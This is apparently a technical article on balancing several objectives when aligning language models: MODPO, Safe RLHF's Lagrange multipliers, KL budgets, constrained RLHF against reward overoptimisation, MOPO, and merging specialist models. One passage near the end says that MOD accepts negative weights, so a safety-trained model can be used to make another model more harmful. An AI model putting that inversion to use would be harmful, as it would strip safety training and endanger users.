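| GDPO, length credit only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward, only GDPO finished with higher accuracy than the original model, but it also produced more overlong answers. A developer who wants a particular result, such as at most 5% of answers over the length limit, still has to find the weights by trial and error, unless the training algorithm adjusts them as multipliers on constraints.

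### The other objectives as a margin

Zhou and colleagues also show how to train for a weighted sum without reinforcement learning. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), applies the earlier formula r = β log(π_β/π0) + β log Z to the combined reward. Subtracting the other objectives' weighted rewards and dividing by w_k leaves the reward for objective k. MODPO then fits this expression to the human judgements about objective k, minimising

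−log σ( (β/w_k) [ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)] − (1/w_k) Σ_{j≠k} w_j [r_j(y_w) − r_j(y_l)] )

where ℓ(y) = log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)], and y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses for objective k. The last term is a margin. It sets how much of the preference the other objectives already account for, and the model has to learn the rest.

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and β is 0.5. If one response is a point more helpful than another but two points less harmless, its combined reward is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points lower. Ordinary DPO on the helpfulness data would make the more helpful response relatively more likely. MODPO's margin is −2, so the best fit instead multiplies the odds of the more helpful response against the other by e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

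In theory, MODPO reaches the same optimum as multi-objective RLHF with the same weights and β, so it divides the divergence in the same way and has the same hidden weights. Zhou and colleagues report that, on a safety task, MODPO produced Pareto fronts at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF with a third of the computation. But MODPO still needs a separate training run for every choice of weights, and it learns from a fixed set of responses.

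### Models that take the weights as input

A developer can avoid the separate runs by writing the weights into the prompt. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) draw random weights for each training prompt and add them as a prefix, such as helpfulness 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3. The model writes two responses, reward models score both on each objective, and the response with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in a DPO update. After training, a user can change the trade-off by changing the prefix.

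The experiments used 11 weightings on two tasks with small PaLM 2 models. The resulting Pareto front was better than every baseline's except one, which came from merging separately trained models. That baseline scored higher on each individual objective but balanced the two less well.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that training on mostly balanced reward weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but collapsed the range of trade-offs the model could produce between humour and helpfulness. Sampling mostly lopsided weights restored that range. Their method, MAESTRO, shifts the sampling during training towards the weights on which the current model scores worst.

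He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put a list of numbers in the prompt, but they use the numbers partly as targets. Besides maximising the weighted sum, they penalise the model if its average rewards stray too far from the numbers. In a toy task where an agent could either fish or gather wood, ordinary weighted-sum training at nine weightings produced agents that mostly pursued one activity, while their single model followed the requested balance. A nearly straight frontier could explain why ordinary training failed, since almost every weighting on a straight line favours one of its ends.

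### Separate distances in a shared network

In principle, conditioning the model on the weights gives each weighting its own divergence. The KL penalty compares the model's distribution for a given prompt and weighting with the base model's, so each weighting works like a separate prompt. With exact optimisation and one β, the model would reach the same tilted policy for each weighting as a separate training run would. In the normal example above, it would diverge from the base model by 8 nats when the user asked for one objective alone and by 4 when the user asked for both equally.

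Gupta and colleagues' method differs from this pattern because its labels show only which response has the higher weighted score. A lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of one point, so the size of the reward no longer trades off against β in the usual way. They used a single reference model and a β of 0.01 for all weightings. Adding the prefix to the reference model's input made no difference to their results.

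All the settings share one set of network weights, so training for one could interfere with another. MAESTRO's results suggest that this interference can be small. Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 8.95 GPU hours, and it matched or exceeded 11 separately trained models that took 101.94 GPU hours in total. Where the shared model did better, the separate models must have fallen short of their optima, because a perfectly trained separate model would do at least as well as a shared one. The shared model may have learned faster because training on one weighting also helped with similar ones.

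The theoretical argument for MAESTRO assumes that one network can come close to the best policy for every weighting at once. This does not happen automatically, because the results are sensitive to how training samples the weightings. A rarely sampled weighting may get a poor policy even though the divergence penalty leaves plenty of room to move away from the base model.

### An early attempt with target scores

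*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) applied an early form of conditioning to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The prompts contained tags that set a target score for one or more objectives, such as 5 for helpfulness. Training rewarded the model for matching the target scores and for doing as well as possible on the other objectives. The table compares a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way with one trained by ordinary DPO on the same data. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10, with a different set of prompts for each objective.

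| Model and tag | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Helpfulness tag | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty tag | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness tag | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Matching tag for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

Guo and colleagues give the last row as their main result and conclude that the method eases the conflict between the objectives. But no single setting produced those three scores. The harmlessness tag cut helpfulness from 7.11 to 4.09. The honesty tag had a modestly higher average than ordinary DPO, while the averages for the other tags were close to or below DPO's. To get the results in the last row, someone would have to recognise which objective mattered for each prompt and choose the tag for it.

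### Trade-offs a weighted sum can miss

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a common objection to weighted sums, which is that they find only the convex parts of a Pareto frontier. Suppose a developer can choose between three policies, which score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) on two objectives. None is worse than another on both objectives. Yet no weights select the third policy, because with weights that sum to 1 it always scores 1.5, while the better of the other two scores at least 2. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows that weighted sums failed to find solutions in the non-convex parts of the frontier in small discrete environments.

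The objection fails if the developer can choose between policies at random. Using the first and second policies half the time each scores (2, 2) on average, which beats the third on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, but can miss some when they must be deterministic. A language model samples its responses, so its policy is random. *Panacea* (2024) proves that weighted sums recover the whole Pareto frontier if the model can represent every distribution over responses.

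A KL limit does not change this conclusion. A half-and-half mixture of two policies gets the average of their rewards, and its KL from the base model is at most the average of theirs. If both policies are within the limit, so is every mixture of them, and the frontier therefore never curves inward.

Mixing two models by averaging their output probabilities gives a valid policy, but the same network may have no setting of its weights that produces it. *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (2025) notes that the policies available to a deep network often form a non-convex set. The frontier can then have dents that a weighted sum of rewards misses even with perfect optimisation.

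Training can also stop early at a poor compromise, which is a failure of the optimiser and can happen even on a convex frontier. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that weighted sums get stuck at Pareto-critical points, and that escaping requires letting one objective get worse for a while. Their method reduces the penalty for harming one objective when the others gain enough. On Llama 3.1 8B, a language model judge gave their method an average score of 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 7.03 for a method that seeks gradient directions good for every objective. But the baselines did not include ordinary weighted-sum RLHF, so the experiment does not show how often weighted sums get stuck.

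A developer who can run two models can get around a dent by sending each prompt to one of them at random. By changing how often each model is used, the developer can get average scores anywhere on the straight line between the two models' scores, which lies above the dent. This would be a poor solution for a style objective such as length, though. If one model's answers are too long and the other's are too short, the average length may be right while every user receives an answer of the wrong length.

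## Setting the shares with constraints

With reward weights, a developer chooses the weights and learns afterwards how much each objective improved. With constraints, the developer decides how well the secondary objectives must do, and training searches for the weights that get them there. For a main reward r, such as helpfulness, and a secondary reward s, such as harmlessness, the problem is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π0) subject to E[s(x, y)] ≥ b

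where b is a floor on the average secondary reward. The standard method attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ to the floor and works with

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0) + λ (E[s] − b)

Training alternates between improving the model at the current value of the multiplier λ and adjusting λ, which rises while the average of s is below b and falls towards zero while it is above b. Between adjustments, this is ordinary weighted-sum training, with a weight of 1 on r and λ on s. With exact optimisation, training therefore ends at the same tilted policy that the right fixed weights would produce, without the developer having to search for those weights.

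### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models, with helpfulness as the main objective and harmlessness as the constraint. Annotators ranked responses separately for each. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62% when a single ranking had to cover both.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the cost model's loss pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The method needs this zero point because rankings only determine the differences between scores, so without the labels any threshold on the average cost would be arbitrary.

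One update cycle has four steps:

1. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores their helpfulness and the cost model scores their harm.
3. The algorithm updates a moving average of the cost, subtracts the threshold to get the excess, and multiplies λ by exp(α × λ × excess), where α is a learning rate.
4. PPO adjusts the model to raise (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ), minus a KL penalty.

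In the second round of training, the threshold was −3, λ started at 0.5 and α was 0.04. If the average cost were −1, the excess would be 2 and λ would rise by 4%, to 0.52. If the average cost were −4, λ would fall to 0.49. Because λ also appears in the exponent, it moves slowly when it is small. At a λ of 0.05, an excess of 2 would raise it by only 0.4%, so a model that has been safe for a long time gets a weak correction when its average cost first exceeds the threshold.

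Dai and colleagues ran three rounds, starting from the instruction-tuned model Alpaca-7B and collecting new preference data each time. Human labellers judged that 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human evaluations, the model's Elo score rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

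If those percentages describe sampled responses, the fall in harmful ones required an average divergence from Alpaca of at least 0.64 nats over the evaluation prompts. But each round's KL penalty applied to divergence from the previous round's model, so the two objectives, which both improved, did not have to share a fixed total distance from Alpaca.

The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the other's expense, and weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should do as well as Safe RLHF, but the seven weights may have been too far apart to include a good one. The fixed-weight reward also lacks the division by 1 + λ, so at the same penalty coefficient a larger weight lets the model move further from the base model. The runs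 may therefore have ended at quite different distances.

### What a floor costs

In a simple case, the Gaussian formula shows how much of the budget a floor uses. Suppose helpfulness and safety are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the budget is 8 nats. Raising safety by b standard deviations to meet its floor uses b²/2 nats, which leaves 8 − b²/2 nats for helpfulness.

| Safety floor | Nats spent on safety | Helpfulness gain | Shadow price of the floor | Helpfulness per extra nat |
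|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.87 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.46 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.65 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.89 | 4.39 | 1.13 |
| above 4 | more than 8 | no solution | – | – |

The shadow price is the rate at which helpfulness would rise if the developer loosened the floor. It equals the multiplier λ at the optimum, so a developer can read it from the training log. It is accurate only for small changes. At a floor of 3 the shadow price is 1.13, but lowering the floor to 2 raises helpfulness by only 0.82 standard deviations.

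The first standard deviation of safety barely reduces helpfulness, while the third reduces it by 0.82. The last column gives the shadow price of the budget, which is the β that would produce the same policy. It rises with the safety floor, so distance becomes scarcer as the developer requires more safety.

*BeaverTails* (2023) describes preference data of the kind Safe RLHF uses. Its helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safety label, which gives some support for assuming independence. A correlation pooled over many prompts can still hide a conflict on the dangerous ones. If the correlation were −0.5, a safety floor of 2 would limit helpfulness to 2, with a shadow price λ of 1. If it were +0.5, training for helpfulness alone would already raise safety by 2, so the floor would not reduce helpfulness and λ would fall to zero.

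Real training usually fixes β instead of K, so adding a safety floor can change the divergence. With β at 0.25 and no floor, helpfulness gains 4 standard deviations at 8 nats. Adding a safety floor of 2 leaves helpfulness at 4 and increases the divergence to 10 nats. Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ reduces the divergence instead. At the same β, the floor of 2 would give the objectives equal weights and gains of 2 each, using only 4 nats. Helpfulness would fall by half, although a fixed limit of 8 nats would have allowed 3.46. A developer who sees helpfulness drop after adding a floor should therefore check the KL before attributing the drop to safety.

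### Floors that training cannot hold

No policy within 8 nats of the base model can raise safety by 4.5 standard deviations. If a developer sets that gain as the floor anyway, λ never stops rising and helpfulness has less and less influence. The model approaches the one that training for safety alone would have produced, with a safety gain of 4 standard deviations and no gain in helpfulness. In the training log, λ climbs while the safety score levels off below the floor and helpfulness keeps falling. A larger budget would make this floor reachable, but no budget is large enough if the best possible responses score below the floor.

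With a fixed β and no division by 1 + λ, every floor is feasible in the normal model, because it puts no upper limit on rewards. The fine-tuned model moves as far from the base model as the floor requires, so an unrealistic floor produces a very large KL, possibly well into overoptimisation.

The multiplier can fail to settle even when the floor is feasible. Agnihotri (2025) observes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that Lagrangian methods often satisfy their constraints weakly or oscillate. One cause is delay, because if λ responds to a moving average, it is still high when the model first reaches the floor, and training overshoots.

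A dent in the frontier can cause oscillation too. Suppose we add a floor of 1.5 on the second objective to the earlier example, where three policies score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). The third policy meets the floor, but no value of λ makes it the best choice. Training moves the model towards the first policy when λ is below 1 and towards the second when λ is above 1, so the model swings between them and meets the floor only on average over time.

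### Stopping each reward while it is still useful

A floor keeps an objective's score from falling too low, but a reward may also need a cap to prevent overoptimisation. Unlike a single β, separate caps can stop the optimisation of a weak reward early without limiting that of a strong one.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by training GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the generated line matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity in place of human judgement.

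They first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They call the reward value at the peak the "proxy point".

The two rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the proxy points found for each reward alone, and that peak made a better target in later training. A developer who finds each reward's limit separately may therefore set the wrong limits for using them together.

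The next step was to compare several ways of using the proxy points in training.

| Method | What training optimises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | KL below a ceiling |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at most its proxy point, KL below a ceiling |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL | Each reward at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL | Each reward equal to its proxy point |

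The last two methods reverse the usual problem by fixing the gains and minimising the distance, as in the earlier formula K = ½ gᵀΣ⁻¹g. Suppose the proxy points are 2 standard deviations above the base model for one reward and 1 for the other. Reaching both takes 2.5 nats if the rewards are independent, 2 if their correlation is +0.5 and 4.7 if it is −0.5. Any distance allowed beyond that goes unused, because more reward would not improve the responses.

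ξ-PPO finished with the highest evaluation score and μ-PPO was close behind. μ-PPO's intent reward drifted past its proxy point, and nothing in that method pushes a reward back down. In ξ-PPO, the multiplier can become negative, so training lowers a reward that overshoots. All-PPO, the only version with pure caps, kept both rewards below their limits but did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

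The comparison with PPO was reasonably fair, since Moskovitz and colleagues used 10 trial runs to choose PPO's fixed weights and 10 runs to find the proxy points. When they trained three times as long, ξ-PPO held its performance better than PPO. They also point out that fixing the weights at the optimal multipliers doesn't guarantee that training converges to the constrained solution. This may be another reason Safe RLHF did better than fixed weights.

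The targets have to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower. Setting them 10% too high pushed the rewards beyond the range where they were useful. A variant that adjusted the targets during a single run also scored well and used much less computation. However, the range of workable targets was small, so the variant's starting guesses may already have included good ones.

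All these methods need some access to the true objective, or a good substitute, to find the proxy points. The experiments covered only two rewards and one small model. Keeping the multipliers stable required bounding them and using little momentum in their updates. The theoretical guarantee applies to averages over training, not to the final model.

### Floors on preferences

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, MOPO, that needs no reward models. It puts the floor on the probability that people would prefer the model's responses to those of a comparison model. MOPO maximises this probability for the main objective, minus a KL penalty, while requiring it to reach a floor for each of the others. The solution is again a tilted policy, in which each secondary objective's multiplier serves as its weight. MOPO calculates the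 factor by which the probability of each response in a fixed dataset should change, then trains the model on that dataset with these factors as weights.

Because the dataset is finite, a model can appear to meet the floor on a secondary objective when it does not. MOPO guards against this by searching for the reweighting of the data, within a small KL divergence of the original, that gives the lowest estimate of that objective, and it applies the floor to that estimate.

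The table shows average normalised scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. Helpfulness was MOPO's main objective. RiC puts target rewards in the prompt, PARM is a single model conditioned on the user's preferences, and MODPO is the margin method from Zhou and colleagues.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.43, 0.46 |
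| PARM | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.48 |
| MODPO | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| MOPO | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO clearly outperformed MODPO on all three models, but its results against PARM and RiC were more mixed. On Mistral, PARM was more helpful than MOPO and equally harmless, and on Llama, RiC was slightly more harmless. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.01 and 0.05, so some of these differences are within the noise.

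MOPO's floors can change during training, although its formulation suggests that they are fixed. Agnihotri and colleagues prove a condition under which a floor leads to a Pareto-optimal model, but checking it requires points on the Pareto frontier, which a developer rarely has. They instead periodically reset each floor to a fraction of the level achieved by a recent version of the model. If the fraction were 0.9 and the model only just met each floor, five resets could lower the floor to 59% of its original level. They also move the reference model forward at each reset, as Safe RLHF does between rounds. Performance was stable across different fractions and reset intervals, but a developer with a firm safety requirement would need to keep the floor fixed.

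### Failures that an average conceals

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every possible response. To make harmful responses rarer, they used a stricter threshold of −3 instead of 0 in the last two rounds.

An average cost of −3 still allows serious failures. Suppose 5% of prompts are dangerous and the model's answers to them average +6.5, well into the harmful range. If its other answers average −3.5, the overall average is exactly −3 and λ does not rise. Because λ weights cost equally on every prompt, training lowers cost wherever a nat of divergence lowers it most, which may be on prompts the model already answered safely.

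A separate floor for dangerous prompts, with its own multiplier, would address this failure. It can use little of an average budget, as in the earlier example of rare safety prompts. A length limit can fail in the same way. MOPO kept the average response length within the requested range, but individual responses could still fall outside it.

Later methods replace the plain average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two from Chittepu and colleagues. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, freezes the model's weights and trades off reward against cost during text generation. This avoids interference between weight updates, but the outputs still move away from the base model's, as they do in best-of-n sampling.

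### Floors on imperfect scores

A floor on a proxy reward doesn't guarantee the same level of true quality. If a safety score contains an independent error with the same spread as true safety, as in the earlier example, training that raises the score by 2 points raises true safety by only 1. To raise true safety by 2, the developer would have to set the floor at 4, which uses 4 nats instead of the 2 needed if the score had no error. With a limit of 8 nats, helpfulness would then gain 2.83 standard deviations instead of 3.46.

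Safe RLHF's cost model made errors of this kind, correctly classifying 85.88% of responses as safe or unsafe on test data from the third round and misclassifying about one in seven. MOPO's pessimistic estimate does not solve this problem, because it reweights judgements without correcting the mistaken ones.

A floor can make overoptimisation worse. A fixed weight pushes a reward up only while the gain justifies the added distance from the base model, but a floor's multiplier keeps growing until the score reaches the floor. If the floor is above the reward's proxy point, where the score stops being useful, training will go past that point, as it did when Moskovitz and colleagues set their targets 10% too high.

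### Where the shortfall falls

When the budget is smaller than expected, only the main objective's gain shrinks. In the example with a safety floor of 2, cutting the budget from 8 to 6 nats lowers the helpfulness gain from 3.46 to 2.83 and leaves safety unchanged. With fixed weights that gave the same gains at 8 nats, both gains would fall by 13%, helpfulness to 3 and safety to 1.73. Constraints are the better choice if safety must not fall, but they make helpfulness more sensitive to errors in estimating the budget.

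Each extra floor leaves less of the budget for helpfulness. Three independent floors of 2 use 6 of the 8 nats, which limits helpfulness to a gain of 2. A fourth uses the remaining 2 nats and leaves helpfulness with no gain, whereas equal weights would have given each of the five objectives a gain of 1.79.

Agnihotri and colleagues' experiment with three objectives shows how far the score on the main objective can fall when the other two are constrained. Training Zephyr for helpfulness alone gave normalised scores of 0.76 for helpfulness, −0.42 for humour and −0.23 for harmlessness. MOPO, with floors on humour and harmlessness, raised those two scores to 0.22 and 0.17, but helpfulness was only 0.39. Some of the difference in helpfulness may come from conflict between the objectives or from the different training methods, so it does not directly measure competition for distance.

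A developer can also set a minimum for helpfulness and make minimizing KL the main objective, as in μ-PPO. The model then moves farther from the base model to make up any shortfall. For qualities with neither a minimum nor a reward, only the pressure to keep that distance small limits their decline.

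## Training objectives separately and merging the models

A developer can train a specialist model for each objective and combine the specialists afterwards, instead of balancing the objectives within one training run. Each specialist has its own divergence budget, but two budgets of 8 nats don't give twice as much room as one, because users receive the combined model's responses and that model has a single distance from the base model. To keep everything both specialists gained, the combined model generally has to move further from the base model than either of them did.

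### Averaging weights or multiplying probabilities

Model merging usually means averaging the specialists' weights, which produces one network of the original size. Another approach keeps all the specialists and multiplies their output probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call their version multi-objective decoding (MOD). For two specialists π1 and π2, and weights w1 and w2 that sum to one, the combined policy is

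π(y|x) ∝ π1(y|x)^w1 · π2(y|x)^w2

where ∝ means "equal, apart from the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one". If one specialist makes a response nine times likelier than the base model does and the other makes it four times less likely, equal weights multiply its probability by √(9 × ¼) = 1.5 before normalisation.

The product is exactly optimal for the weighted reward if the specialists are perfectly trained. Specialist i is then the tilted policy for its own reward, proportional to π0 exp(rᵢ/β). Raising each specialist to the power of its weight and multiplying leaves a single factor of π0, because the weights sum to one, and the exponents add:

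π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp( (w1 r1 + w2 r2)/β )

Training on the weighted sum of the rewards with the same β would reach the same policy. If the developer multiplies the separately trained policies instead, they can change the weights without retraining and don't need the reward models.

The specialists' penalty coefficients also affect how much each reward counts in the merged model. If specialist i was trained with coefficient βᵢ, each point of its reward has an effective weight of wᵢ/βᵢ. With equal wᵢ, a point of reward therefore counts twice as much for a specialist trained at β = 0.25 as for one trained at 0.5.

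### What happens to the two budgets

In the earlier example of two independent, normally distributed rewards with β at 0.25, each specialist gains 4 standard deviations on its own objective and nothing on the other, at a distance of 8 nats from the base model. The general form of the product adds a multiple cᵢ of each specialist's log-ratio, log(πᵢ/π0), to the base model's log-probabilities. The coefficients cᵢ do not have to sum to one.

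| Combination | Coefficients | Gain on each objective | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist, chosen at random for each response | – | 2 | 7.3 |
| Equal product | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Product stretched by √2 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 2.83 | 8 |
| Full product | 1 and 1 | 4 | 16 |

The equal product moves back towards the base model, to the point that equally weighted training reaches at the same β. If it is extended to 8 nats from the base model, it exactly matches joint training at that distance. The full product keeps both specialists' gains, but its distance is the sum of their distance limits. Merging therefore does not increase the divergence available to the two objectives. Choosing a specialist at random gives the same gains as the equal product, but at nearly twice the distance.

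An equal product ends up even closer to the base model when the objectives conflict. At a correlation of −0.5, it gains only 1 on each objective and is 2 nats from the base model. Doubling the coefficients raises the gain on each objective to 2 and the distance to 8 nats, which again matches joint training. Adding more specialists also brings an equal product closer to the base model. With ten independent specialists, it gains 0.4 on each objective at 0.8 nats, so the merge may seem to have failed when the model has only moved very little. A fair comparison with joint training requires both models to be at the same KL from the base model.

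Merging is not guaranteed to bring the model closer to the base model than the specialists are when rewards are far from normally distributed. Suppose the base model's answers to a risky question are useful but unsafe 49.95% of the time, safe but useless 49.95% of the time, and both safe and useful 0.1% of the time. The helpfulness specialist gives the useful but unsafe answer 89.99% of the time, the safe but useless one 0.01%, and the safe and useful one 10%. The harmlessness specialist has the same probabilities with the first two answers swapped. Each specialist is about 1 nat from the base model. Their equally weighted product gives the safe and useful answer 84% of the time, because it is the only answer with more than a 0.01% probability under both specialists. The merged model answers this question much better than either specialist, but it is 5.4 nats from the base model, which exceeds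 a budget of 2 nats that both specialists met.

The reason for the limit determines whether the full product's 16 nats are acceptable. If the developer set 8 nats because each reward model is reliable only that far, the full product may be no riskier than the specialists, since in the normal model it pushes each reward no further than its own specialist did. Separate training then has the same advantage over a single β that separate reward caps have. If the limit protects old abilities, movement in both directions counts toward it.

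### Combining specialists token by token

Computing the product exactly would require normalising over every possible response. MOD instead works one token at a time. At each position, it takes the weighted sum of the specialists' log-probabilities and chooses the token with the highest total.

This shortcut doesn't account for whether the specialists' predictions will match later in the response. Suppose both begin an answer with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "Yes" they write the same continuation, but after "No" each gives 99% probability to a continuation that the other gives 1%. The exact product starts with "Yes" 83% of the time, because neither "No" continuation is likely under both specialists, while a token-by-token product starts with "Yes" 50% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that combining models token by token may reduce performance.

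Imperfect specialists weaken the guarantee too. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss from combining them is at most 2e^C times the largest error in any response's log-probability, where C is an upper limit on KL(base‖specialist) for each specialist. They describe C as a small constant, but at 8 nats the multiplier is about 6,000, so the bound guarantees little for specialists that have moved that far.

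The experiments are more encouraging. Starting from a supervised 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the researchers used PPO to train separate specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. When all three objectives counted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of a model made by averaging the specialists' weights. MOD also beat weight averaging on every pair of objectives, but joint training balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did. On Reddit summaries, with specialists for quality and faithfulness, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs than either weight averaging or joint training.

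Those comparisons don't show how much reward each method got per nat of KL divergence from the base model. Shi and colleagues could not measure MOD's KL directly because it picks the top token instead of sampling, so they offered example responses as evidence that it had stayed near the base model.

They also combined a 7-billion-parameter model for code with two 13-billion-parameter models, one for safety and one for general quality. The formula's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the three models weren't all trained from the same base with the same penalty. The results depended heavily on the weight given to each model.

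| Model | Reasoning (BBH) | Mathematics (GSM) | Coding (Codex) | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code specialist | 49.1 | 33 | 41.7 | 5 |
| Safety specialist | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Quality specialist | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Nearly equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| Weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

Merging the three specialists with nearly equal weights produced better reasoning than any specialist alone, but worse code than all three. Putting most of the weight on the code specialist gave the best coding score, and the merged model was still much better at mathematics than the code specialist alone.

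MOD also allows negative weights, which raises a safety problem. Another experiment combined a model trained on helpfulness preferences with one trained on safety preferences. Changing their weights from 1 and 0 to 4 and −3 raised the helpfulness score from 7.28 to 8.68 and lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −13.78. Anyone who can run a safety-trained model with a negative weight can use it to make another model more harmful. At weights of 5 and −4, MOD still produced fluent harmful text, while averaging the models' parameters with the same weights produced one word repeated over and over.

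### The product as a compromise between reference models

A result about training with several reference models explains what the product does. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers a penalty on the weighted average of a policy's KL divergences from several models. With weights αᵢ that sum to one, the exact optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref,1(y|x)^α1 · π_ref,2(y|x)^α2 · … · exp( r(x, y)/β )

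Without the reward term, this is the product of the reference models. The product of two specialists is therefore the policy with the smallest average KL from them. In the example with 8-nat specialists, the equal product is 4 nats from each specialist and 4 from the base model.

The order of the divergence also matters here. With the reference models first, the policy with the smallest average divergence is the average of their probabilities, which is equivalent to choosing a specialist at random. This average keeps any response that at least one model could produce, whereas the product keeps only responses that all of them could produce. Suppose a helpfulness specialist gives a dangerous response 50% of the time and a harmlessness specialist gives it once in a million. The average gives that response 25% of the time, while the equally weighted product gives it a probability of only 0.07%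 before normalisation. Multiplying the probabilities therefore suits a developer who wants any one specialist to be able to rule out a response.

The same idea can be used within a single training run. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes DAR, a method whose reference is an interpolation between the initial model and the current one. On all three datasets tested, DAR reached higher rewards at a lower reported KL than methods with a fixed reference. But the reported KL for DAR is also interpolated, so its advantage may partly reflect the change of reference, as with resets.

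### Rewarded soups

Running every specialist for every token is expensive. Averaging their weights avoids this cost, but the specialists must have the same architecture and the same starting point. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, established the method for models trained on different rewards:

1. Start from one pretrained model and fine-tune a separate copy on each reward.
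2. Average the copies' weights, θ = λ1θ1 + λ2θ2 + …, with non-negative coefficients that sum to one.
3. Try several sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the one that best suits the user.

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the output scores change roughly in proportion, so averaging the specialists' weights has nearly the same effect as averaging their log-probabilities. This is an approximation because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, but Shi and colleagues note that the two methods are identical when the specialists differ only in a final linear layer. To the extent that the approximation holds, an averaged model tends to move back towards the base model, as an equal product does.

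Rame and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with one reward for how complete a summary was and another for whether it was factual. They compared the averaged models with several joint training runs at different reward weights by measuring the area between each frontier and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The areas for averaging and joint training were 0.367 and 0.340 on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts. Averaging the models from two training runs therefore produced about as good trade-offs as the larger number of joint runs. The areas reflect only rewards, so they don't show which models had moved further from the base model.

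The averaged models' rewards also lay above the straight line between the specialists' rewards. In the normal model, they would lie exactly on that line, because moving half as far in each direction gives half of each gain. Here, half the movement kept more than half the gain, as one would expect if each reward was levelling off by the end of training.

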